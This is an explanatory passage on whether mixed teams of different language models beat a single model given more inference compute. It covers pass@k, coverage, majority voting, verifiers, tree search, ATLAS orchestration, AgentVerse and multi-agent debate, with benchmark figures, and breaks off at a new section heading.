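# Teams of different language models compared with scaling up one model at inference time

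## What is being compared, and on which tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and continues it. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which continuation it produces. Developers then have two broad ways to get better answers without training again. One is test-time scaling, which means spending more computation while answering, by having the model reason for longer or attempt the same question many times. The other is a mixed team (papers usually write "heterogeneous"), a system in which models with different weights work on the same question. Most mixed teams have an orchestrator, a model that decides which other models, called workers, to call, what instructions to give them, and how to use their answers. Because a mixed team makes several calls, it also spends more computation than a single model answering once, so a higher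 score for the team doesn't show whether the gain came from combining different models or from the extra computation.

### How a model answers, and why two runs differ

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, while higher temperatures make it draw less probable tokens more often. A number called the random seed determines the sequence of draws. One different token early in a solution can change everything after it, so the same model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next.

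Changing only the random seed can change scores a great deal on a small test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models twenty times each on three mathematics tests, varying only the seed. On the smallest test, which had 30 problems, scores varied by up to 15 percentage points. Moving a model to different hardware shifted its score by as much as 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. They tested small models from early 2025, and scores can vary less when a model solves nearly every problem. Even so, a gain of two or three points on such a small test still needs several runs to confirm it.

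### Why models of similar size have different skills

Pre-training, the first pass over raw text, gives a base model its general knowledge. Post-training comes next. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, which often rewards answers that a program can check. Post-training can change a model a lot. According to *MiMo* (2025), a report on a model with 7 billion weights, it raised one base model's score from 32.9% to 68.2% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 29.1% to 49.3% on a programming test.

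Models trained with different recipes have different strengths. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares the Olmo reasoning model with Qwen 3 32B, which has the same number of weights. The two score almost the same on the 2024 mathematics competition, at 80.6% and 80.8%. Olmo leads by 31 points on a test of following precise instructions, while Qwen leads by 10 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7 on contest programming. The models differ in the raw text they learned from as well as in post-training, so post-training is not the only cause of these gaps.

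A mixed team tries to exploit such profiles, but training can also combine specialised skills in one model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialists from one generalist, in areas such as coding and office work, and then using all twelve as teachers for a single model. If little of their skill is lost in this step, one model can do much of what would otherwise require a team.

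### Four arrangements on one problem

A simple example problem is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. There are 333 multiples of 3, 199 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of 15. The multiples of 15 are counted in both of the first two groups, so they must be subtracted twice, which leaves 333 + 199 − 2 × 66 = 400. Subtracting them only once is an easy mistake and gives 466. Real test problems are much harder, but the same kind of mistake is possible.

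A single model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. A longer chain gives the model room to try a smaller case and notice a mistake. This uses tokens for both the reasoning and the answer, and the same model decides the final answer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that Pangu-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, solved 18 of 30 competition problems when it answered directly and 26 when it could reason first.

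When a model is sampled many times, each additional attempt uses roughly as many tokens as the first. Ten attempts might give 400 six times and 466 four times, in which case a majority vote picks 400. The choice can also be made by a verifier, which is anything that scores or checks a candidate answer, such as unit tests, a reward model (a network that outputs a score for an answer) or another language model. Voting requires that separate attempts can give identical answers, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters but not programs, which rarely match line for line. Tree search uses the verifier to score partial solutions and continues only from the promising ones, so the verifier's mistakes affect the search before a solution is complete.

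In a same-model team ("homogeneous" in the papers), the members are copies of one model with different prompts, roles or tools. Li and colleagues write each member as Aᵢ(·) = M(πᵢ, ·), where the model M stays fixed and only the role prompt πᵢ changes. One copy might plan the count, another carry it out and a third look for errors. The team's compute use is measured as the total length of all the messages its members write. In the four designs Li and colleagues tested, the final answer came from the copy that executes a plan, a copy that revises a first draft, an aggregator that takes the most frequent answer after a debate, or a judge that reads an argument between two opposing sides. Since every copy has the same weights, a copy acting as critic may well make the same mistake it is supposed to catch.

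An orchestrator with different workers might send the question to one model with a good record in number theory and to another that is strong at code and can write a short program to check all 999 integers. *Team of Thoughts* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type. If the workers return 466 and 400, the orchestrator can pick one answer or use synthesis, which means reading both and writing a new final answer. The total cost includes the orchestrator's tokens and those of every worker, at different prices. A router is simpler. It sends each question to one model and does not combine answers.

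### Pass@1, pass@k and coverage

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a single attempt solves, and pass@k is the share that at least one of k attempts solves. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of four problems and gets 4, 3, 1 and 0 of them right. Its pass@1 is 8 out of 16, or 50%. Its pass@4 is 3 out of 4, or 75%. For values of k in between, if c of n attempts at a problem are right, the chance that k attempts picked at random include a right one is

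1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the third problem and k = 2 this is 1 − 3/6 = 1/2, and averaging over the four problems gives a pass@2 of 62.5%.

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate answer is right, whichever model wrote it. A method that selects among the candidates cannot score higher than coverage. In the example, a perfect verifier would score 75%, but a majority vote would score only 50% if the three wrong answers to the third problem agree. Adding a second model that can solve the fourth problem raises coverage to 100%, but the team's score rises only if the selection method picks the new answer. Synthesis can in principle exceed coverage, because its answer need not be among the candidates.

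In practice, a model can solve many more problems with several attempts than with one. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Think averaged 70% to 72% on a 2026 mathematics competition, depending on the seed, while its coverage over eight attempts (pass@8) was 87% to 90%. Coverage can also vary more between seeds than the average does. On the same problems, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's average varied by less than 3 points between seeds, while its pass@8 varied by 13.

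### The tests

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for school students with 30 problems a year, so each problem in a year's set is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so grading only requires comparing two numbers.

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Expert validators answered every question correctly, while at most one in three non-experts answered any given question correctly. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell the states apart. The uncertainty principle makes the energy of the shorter-lived state uncertain by a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴, is larger than that. A script reads the chosen letter, and guessing scores about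 25%.

Humanity's Last Exam covers a wider range of subjects, with multiple-choice and short-answer questions from experts. Each question has a known answer that a quick internet search does not find. Scores depend heavily on the set-up, including whether the model may use tools such as search.

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test whether a model can write short Python programs. A program gets credit only if it passes every unit test. The plus sign marks a larger set of tests than the original benchmark had, which can lower scores. Li and colleagues found that Pangu-7B passed 157 of 164 problems on the original HumanEval and 148 on HumanEval+. LiveCodeBench collects harder problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so evaluators can use only problems newer than a model's training data. SWE-Bench Pro is closer to a programmer's job, because the model gets a real code repository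 and a description of a change, and its code has to pass new tests without breaking what already worked.

Several of these tests can no longer separate the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest level that any model reaches. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. Their index is

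S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. It runs from 0 to 1, and 29 of the 60 tests they studied scored 0.7 or more. Older tests and smaller tests tended to score higher.

GPQA Diamond is a clear case. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, dated 1 September 2026, the best score is 95.45% and the fifth-best is 93.94%, a difference of three questions. The formula gives an index of 0.97. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in the standard error, which raises the index. With all 198 questions, the index would be 0.64, and the test would still be a poor basis for ranking models. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

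AIME is also nearly saturated. Wong and colleagues measured a pass@1 of about 94% for DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, a 2025 model, on the 2024 and 2025 exams. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a far harder set of problems, so AIME is of little use for evaluating the strongest models of late 2026.

For the shorter coding tests, the most useful figures also come from Wong and colleagues, who tested 2025 models. Six of their seven models scored between 89% and 96% on HumanEval+, which is close to the ceiling. The same six scored between 79% and 84% on MBPP+, which looks more like stagnation. Their LiveCodeBench scores ranged from 46% to 76%, though a limit of 4,096 tokens on coding tasks probably lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

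Models still have room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page with 55.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports newer scores with tools of 74.2% for that model, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

The top score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 holds the top score, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI recommended the test in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) because solutions to the older SWE-bench Verified had leaked into training data. It withdrew the recommendation after an audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some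 have tests that reject correct code, and others have tests that accept incomplete code. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% score must come from unsound ones.

### Better than what?

The easiest baseline is one call to the best member, the team's strongest model. A team that scores below this baseline is of little use. The best member changes from test to test. Among the seven models in Wong and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V3.2 Exp led on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and Gemini 3 Flash led on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, so the baseline for each test should be the strongest model on that test. If that model already scores 95%, no team can gain more than five percentage points.

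A team of different models can beat a single call to one model just by making more attempts. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V3.2 Exp solved 76.5% of the problems in one attempt, while at least one of the seven models solved 90.5%. Five attempts by DeepSeek alone reached 88.5% (pass@5), so repeating one model recovers about 12 of the 14 points. The two higher figures are coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, and a real system would need a perfect way of selecting answers to reach either.

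This is why the best member at equal budget is a much harder baseline. An equal budget can mean the same tokens, calls or money, and the choice of unit can change the result. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI recorded about 23,300 tokens per question for the small model GPT OSS 20B and about 4,800 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The small model used almost five times as many tokens, but its answers cost roughly a fourteenth as much at the listed output prices. A team of inexpensive models can therefore use more tokens than a single larger model and still cost less.

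The remaining baseline is a team of copies of one model, with the same number of members, roles and rule for combining answers as the mixed team. If the mixed team still wins at equal budget, the most likely explanation is that its members have different weights. The copies have to be of the mixed team's best member. Otherwise, the mixed team may win only because it includes a stronger model.

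## Scaling up one model: longer reasoning, repeated sampling and tree search

The better a single model can use extra computation, the harder it is for a mixed team to beat its best member on the same budget.

### Longer reasoning

In 2022, developers often taught a model a new task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps to each example, and the model then wrote out its own steps on new questions. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples left out the steps, but when they included them it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. Eight examples with steps raised the score of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of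 grade-school word problems.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the gain came just from writing more tokens, since each token gives the model another round of computation. They had a second model, LaMDA 137B, write a row of dots before its answer. It scored 6.4%, against 6.5% with no reasoning and 14.3% with real reasoning. When it wrote the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. So the steps had to have content and come before the answer. Small models didn't benefit. PaLM 8B's score fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and small models in general wrote fluent but illogical steps.

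Developers use reinforcement learning to train newer models to reason at length without examples in the prompt. During training, the model writes many solutions to a problem, and the reasoning that led to right answers is made more probable. When Li and colleagues switched on Pangu-7B's reasoning mode, its scores rose on other tests besides AIME. It answered 152 GPQA Diamond questions correctly, up from 136, and gained one point on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.6%.

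Budget forcing, another method, makes a model reason past the point where it would normally stop by adding the word "Wait" to the end of its reasoning. In *ATLAS*, Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) ran eight rounds of this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already reasons before answering. The model answered one more question correctly on GPQA Diamond and solved five more of the 175 problems on LiveCodeBench. These gains are much smaller than what Pangu-7B gained from switching reasoning on, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the reasoning a model does by default.

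### Majority voting

Self-consistency is a majority vote over several chains of thought. It returns the most common final answer, even when the solutions reach it by different reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions per question at a temperature above zero. This raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, but the much weaker UL2 20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

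Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model had assigned to the whole solution. This gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count. The model had assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions, so these probabilities were of little use for verifying its answers.

Voting can be faster than longer reasoning because its attempts can run at the same time, while a long chain of reasoning has to be written in order. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

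### Why coverage rises when the vote does not

Suppose a model answers the counting problem from the previous section with 400, which is right, 60% of the time and with 466 the other 40%. On a harder problem, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A majority vote is right only if more than half of the attempts are.

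| Attempts | Counting problem: coverage | Counting problem: vote | Harder problem: coverage | Harder problem: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 99% | 68% | 83% | 16% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 85% | over 99.9% | 2% |

Coverage approaches 100% on both problems. Voting becomes more accurate on the counting problem, but on the harder one it gets worse with every extra attempt, because the model's most common answer is wrong. The right answer can still win with less than half of the attempts. If the 70% of attempts that are wrong were spread evenly over ten answers, each would get about 7%, and the right answer would win almost any large vote with 30%.

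In an experiment nobody knows p, so evaluators have to estimate coverage from a limited number of attempts. If 3 of 10 attempts are right, an obvious estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%. This is too low on average. The chance of five failures, (1 − p)⁵, is a curve that bends upwards, so errors in the estimate of p don't cancel out, and the estimated chance of failure comes out too high. The pass@k formula from the previous section avoids this. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, it gives

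1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%.

Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, 21 contain only wrong ones. Each group of five is a fair sample of five independent attempts, so the estimate equals the true pass@5 on average over repeated experiments. The formula works only for k up to n, and it gives 100% whenever fewer than k attempts are wrong.

### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used this formula to measure how high coverage can go. They tested models on word problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH, formal proofs that the program Lean can check, contest programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and requests from code repositories. Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250.

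Coverage rose steadily on all five. For most models and tasks, the curve

c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ)

fits the coverage c after k attempts, with a and b both negative numbers that depend on the model and the test. On SWE-bench Lite coverage went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. A curve through just those two points would give about 61% at 500 attempts, so each doubling adds a few points, and the cost doubles too.

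The best published score on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%, from an early mixed team of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A weaker model beat it by making many more attempts. However, the comparison favours the weaker model, because the benchmark's grading tests also picked out its successful attempts, and a programmer with a new bug often has no such tests. Brown and colleagues also found that five attempts per issue by DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

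Without an automatic check, little of the extra coverage turned into correct final answers. On MATH, the coverage of Llama 3 8B rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For many problems, correct answers were among the candidates but were too rare to win a vote, and the reward model failed to select them.

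### Choosing with a verifier

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a verifier. The model writes N complete solutions, the verifier scores each one, and the software returns the solution with the highest score. A weighted version adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give 400 and score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, while one gives 466 and scores 0.9. Plain best-of-N returns 466, but the weighted version returns 400, with a total of 1.6. A single overrated solution is therefore less likely to determine the weighted result.

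Brown and colleagues tried both versions with a reward model, and both levelled off at around 100 attempts. To test whether this was because models reach rare right answers by luck, through reasoning that no verifier could recognise as sound, they read 105 of the 8B model's solutions to GSM8K problems that had ended in the right answer. More than 90% had valid reasoning, even on problems that the model rarely solved, so there was sound reasoning for a better verifier to recognise.

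Newer reward models haven't closed this gap. Qin and colleagues used one to select among eight solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This raised the GPQA Diamond score from 83.3% to 83.8%, a gain of one question, and the LiveCodeBench score from 77.1% to 78.9%. A majority vote on GPQA Diamond gave 83.3%, the same as a single attempt.

Unit tests are usually more reliable, but they can also give wrong results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results when rerun on the same code. For 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. A model that makes many attempts can also pass an unreliable test by chance.

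### Tree search

A verifier that scores only finished solutions can't save computation by stopping a bad attempt early. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge partial solutions instead. Their main example is the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

Each step replaces two numbers with their result, so a full solution takes three steps. GPT-4 first proposes several possible moves, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates each remaining set of numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times per set to reduce noise. The software keeps the five best sets and expands each in the same way. For longer problems, the software follows one branch at a time. If a branch's rating falls too low, it returns to the previous step and tries the next option.

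On 100 fairly hard games, a single chain of thought solved 4% and a vote over 100 chains solved 9%. Tree search solved 45% when it kept one option per step and 74% when it kept five. Choosing perfectly among 100 separate chains would have solved 49%. The amount of computation doesn't explain tree search's advantage, since it used about 5,500 tokens per game and the 100 chains used about 6,700. The tree did cost more, at $0.74 against $0.47. About 60% of the single chains made the game unsolvable with their first step.

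Backtracking mattered more in small crosswords, which need up to ten steps. The full method filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 20% without backtracking. It also failed some puzzles because GPT-4 made mistakes as a verifier. GPT-4 rejected the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling, so the search abandoned correct branches.

Yao and colleagues also split the work on the Game of 24 between two models. GPT-3.5 alone solved 19% of games with tree search. When GPT-4 proposed moves and GPT-3.5 rated them, the pair solved 64%, but with the roles reversed they solved 31%. So good proposals mattered more than good ratings, and a cheaper model could do the rating with a moderate loss of accuracy. These games suit tree search unusually well because they divide into short steps that are easy to judge. On 100 GSM8K questions, a simple version of the method raised GPT-4's score only from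 86% to 90%.

### Matching the method to the problem

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared several of these methods on 500 MATH problems with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model. Their verifier was a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. To train it, they had PaLM 2-S* finish solutions many times from each intermediate step and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They had first trained a verifier on a public set of human ratings of GPT-4's solutions, but wrong solutions from PaLM 2 could easily get high scores from it.

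They used the verifier for best-of-N and for beam search, a form of tree search with a fixed width. With a width of 16 and four continuations per step, the model writes 16 first steps, the verifier picks the best four, and the model writes four next steps for each, for 16 again. This repeats until the solutions are complete. Beam search did better than best-of-N with small budgets but often did worse with larger ones.

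Sorting the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them helps explain why. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, because a more extensive search finds more solutions that score well but are wrong. Some of these repeated empty steps at the end, and others had only one or two steps. Beam search did better on the third and fourth levels, where the model seldom found a right solution on its own. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

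Another way to use the budget is to have the model revise its answer repeatedly. Prompting alone did little for this, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. The revised answers improved on average, but about 38% of right answers became wrong at the next revision, so a vote or a verifier had to choose among all the versions. The model did best on easy problems when the whole budget went to revisions, and on harder ones when it was split between revisions and fresh attempts.

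Choosing the best mix for each level of difficulty beat best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example 64 attempts instead of 256. This comparison excludes the 2,048 samples that Snell and colleagues used to find the difficulty of each problem, many more than the method saved. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less computation.

They also asked whether extra attempts by a small model can replace a larger one. A model with M times as many weights costs M times as much both to pre-train and to run. If pre-training the small model costs X and running it costs Y, the large one costs M(X + Y) in total. For the same total, the small model can multiply its running costs by

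M + (M − 1)·X/Y.

The paper estimates the ratio of pre-training compute to inference compute as three times the number of pre-training tokens divided by the number of tokens the model will write in use. Its large model had about 14 times as many weights as the small one. If a model writes 0.16 tokens in use for every pre-training token, the small model can use about 258 times the compute of a single attempt on each question and still match the large model's total compute. If it writes 22 tokens for every pre-training token, the factor is about 16. With the larger allowance, the small model often beat a single attempt by the large one on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, or for a model that answers many questions, the larger model was usually the better use of compute.

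### Leaving the budget to the model: ATLAS

In ATLAS, the system that Qin and colleagues tested, an orchestrator model decides how many attempts each problem needs. It reads the problem and can either send it to a new solver or stop and write the final answer. Each solver works without seeing earlier attempts and returns an answer, a summary of its reasoning and method, and a confidence rating. The orchestrator reviews all of these and chooses again, up to a limit of eight solvers. It has instructions not to solve the problem itself, not to treat one confident candidate as enough evidence, and to give agreement more weight when the solvers used different methods.

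In the main version of ATLAS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both the orchestrator and every solver. The tests were 100 questions from a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 175 LiveCodeBench problems, GPQA Diamond, and BabyVision, which has 388 questions about images. The table compares ATLAS with a loop in which the model revises its answer at least twice, and with a method that synthesizes an answer from eight attempts by the same model.

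| | HLE, corrected | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.0% | 77.1% | 83.3% | 19.6% |
| At least two revisions | 58.0% | 82.3% | 85.4% | 21.1% |
| Eight attempts, then synthesis | 58.0% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 23.2% |
| ATLAS | 56.0% | 82.3% | 85.9% | 23.7% |
| Solvers per question in ATLAS | 2.39 | 1.85 | 2.14 | 2.79 |
| Cost per question, eight attempts | $3.71 | $1.51 | $0.97 | $0.56 |
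| Cost per question, ATLAS | $1.59 | $0.53 | $0.35 | $0.27 |

ATLAS beat a single attempt on all four tests, but it was not clearly more accurate than the best fixed method. On HLE it scored two points lower than both alternatives, though with 100 questions each score has a standard error of about five points. The saving was much clearer, as ATLAS cost 35% to 48% as much as eight attempts with synthesis. It reached the limit of eight solvers on only one of 861 questions, and it stopped after one solver on 72 of the LiveCodeBench problems despite the warning in its prompt.

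The orchestrator can sometimes overrule a majority because it reads the solvers' reasoning. On a GPQA question about which of four molecules has a particular kind of symmetry, four solvers chose one molecule and three chose another. The orchestrator identified that the reasoning of all four solvers in the majority assumed a flat shape, and that the minority's reasoning explained why the side groups break it. It picked the minority answer, which was right. On GPQA questions where the right answer had no majority, ATLAS still answered correctly 36.7% of the time.

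Qin and colleagues then changed one part at a time. They kept Sonnet as the solver and tried the cheaper Claude Haiku and the more expensive Claude Opus as the orchestrator. GPQA scores were 82.8% with Haiku, 85.9% with Sonnet and 86.9% with Opus. Haiku called slightly more solvers than Opus, so its lower score probably came from worse judgement of the answers. Switching off the orchestrator's extended reasoning lowered the score by one point but did not change the average number of solvers.

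In another experiment, a separate call wrote the final answer from the collected candidates. Qin and colleagues take the result as evidence that the orchestrator benefits from having followed the whole process, but the accuracy figures barely support this. With the separate call, the system answered one more question correctly on HLE, three fewer on LiveCodeBench and the same number on the other two benchmarks. The call also raised the cost on all four, which is reason enough to leave it out.

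The gains also depended on the model. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B in every role, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 47.4% to 59.4%. With GPT-5.2 in every role, the HLE score rose only from 55% to 56% or 57%, depending on the reasoning setting.

Two extensions are relevant to the comparison with mixed teams. In the first, the orchestrator can give a solver an instruction, such as to try another method or check a doubtful step. This version still uses only Sonnet, and it scored 60.0% on HLE and 89.1% on LiveCodeBench. In the second, the orchestrator can choose among Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as solvers, and it scored 60.0% and 85.6%. Sonnet with instructions tied with the three-model version on HLE, beat it on LiveCodeBench, and cost less on both, even though the three models included the stronger Opus.

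### When the model is consistently wrong

More attempts help only if some of them are right. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one right answer. At 0.01%, it needs about 30,000. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, eight small models from the Pythia family solved none of the contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem, probably because they had seen too little code in training. Complete failure was rare for stronger models on easier tests. Llama 3 70B failed all 10,000 attempts on just one of 128 GSM8K problems, and the dataset's answer to that problem was wrong.

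A more common difficulty is that the model sometimes finds the right answer but gives a wrong one more often. Longer reasoning can fix this because it changes how often the model reaches each answer. If it raises the share of right answers on the harder problem in the earlier example from 30% to 60%, a vote that almost always failed will usually succeed. Pangu-7B's 16 extra right answers on GPQA Diamond show that such shifts can be large.

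Reasoning doesn't help if the model misunderstands the problem in the same way each time. Wei and colleagues give the example of a 4-foot wire cut into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B wrote out its steps, multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24 pieces. The larger PaLM 540B first converted feet to inches and got 8. Asking a model to check its own work often fails for a similar reason. When Qin and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 criticise its drafts and stop once it found no fault, it accepted its first draft on most questions and answered one fewer GPQA question correctly.

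A good verifier can pick out a correct answer however rare it is. Lean is the closest to a perfect verifier because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so one valid proof among 10,000 attempts is enough. For ordinary mathematics and science questions, the reward models in these experiments recovered only a small part of the available coverage. Coverage still limits what a verifier can achieve, which is why even beam search with a trained verifier made so little progress on the hardest problems in Snell and colleagues' study.

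## Teams made of copies of one model

Copies of one model working as a team can read each other's messages and build on what the others have found, which isn't possible when the model makes many independent attempts at a question. The team is worth the extra complexity only if it beats a vote over independent attempts that uses as much computation.

Several research groups built teams of this kind in 2023. In CAMEL, two copies worked on a task by conversing, with one giving instructions as the user and the other following them as the assistant. In MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitated software companies, copies took roles such as programmer and tester and passed documents and code to one another.

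### What copies can and cannot add

A role prompt changes which answers a model is likely to write. A copy instructed to look for errors may examine a step that the copy writing the solution did not check. Each copy also has its own context, the text it reads before it writes, so a reviewer can judge a solution without reading the false starts that led to it, and a team can handle more text than fits into one copy's context. Copies can use different tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and they can work at the same time.

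Prompting one copy to act as a chemist doesn't add knowledge of chemistry to the weights that all the copies share. If the weights don't contain a fact, the copies can't produce it through discussion unless they can work it out from what they know. A search engine can supply the fact, but a single copy could use the search engine too.

### AgentVerse: recruit, discuss, act, evaluate

Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *AgentVerse*, described a general design for such teams with four stages:

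1. **Recruitment.** One copy, the recruiter, reads the goal and writes descriptions of suitable experts. Each description becomes the prompt of another copy.
2. **Discussion.** In the horizontal version, every expert proposes a decision, and the system combines the proposals, for example by summarising them. In the vertical version, one expert proposes a solution and revises it until the others have no more objections or a limit is reached. The vertical version suits mathematics and programming, where the team needs a single refined answer.
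3. **Action.** The experts carry out the decision, for example by running code.
4. **Evaluation.** A person or another copy compares the result with the goal and writes feedback. If the goal is unmet, the feedback goes back to the recruiter, which can change the team.

One task asked for the rules of the 24-point game, a program to solve it, and examples of similar games. In the first round, the expert responsible for the similar games left them out. The evaluator pointed this out, and the team added a similar game in the next round.

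The experiments compared a single chain of thought with two versions of the system. "Solo" had all four stages but only one expert in the discussion, and "Group" had several. The table gives scores on HumanEval, on logic grid puzzles, and on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages.

| | Chain of thought | Solo | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.0% |
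| GPT-4, logic puzzles | 59.5% | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4, MGSM | 95.2% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-3.5, MGSM | 80.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% |

With GPT-4 on HumanEval, Solo solved six more problems than chain of thought, and Group solved three more than Solo. The discussion between experts therefore added about a third of the gain, and the other stages added the rest. On MGSM, the discussion lowered the score with both models. In about 10% of GPT-3.5's errors on MGSM, a copy with the right answer gave it up after wrong feedback from another copy. Chen, Su and colleagues did not see GPT-4 copies give up right answers in this way.

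The researchers also designed ten tasks that each required at least two tools. AgentVerse completed nine, while a single agent completed three. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools and reading the results before it continues. In six of its seven failures, the single agent stopped before it had met all the requirements. An evaluation stage should catch this kind of mistake, so a single agent with an evaluator might have closed much of the gap.

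### A debate, round by round

In a debate team, the copies usually have no special roles. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), each copy first answered the question independently. The software then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated response. After a fixed number of rounds, the copies usually converged on one answer.

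In one of their examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the first round, one copy set up the wrong equation and arrived at 225 by trial and error, while the other calculated 595. In the second round, the first copy corrected the number of rubies to 140 but subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. The second copy kept its answer. In the third round, both gave 595.

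A vote between two copies that disagree ends in a tie. Du and colleagues found debates in which every copy was wrong at first and the team still reached the right answer. Debate can therefore solve problems that choosing among the initial answers cannot.

In one study, three copies of ChatGPT debated for two rounds. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, one copy scored 67.0%, a vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On GSM8K, one copy scored 77%, a vote 81% and debate 85%, each with a standard error of about four points, so debate's lead over the vote there could be chance. A debate of this length also needs at least six answers, compared with three for a vote among three copies.

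Du and colleagues also found that the copies agreed with one another rather easily. Prompts that made each copy keep its own solution for longer led to longer debates and better final answers.

### Debate compared with a vote

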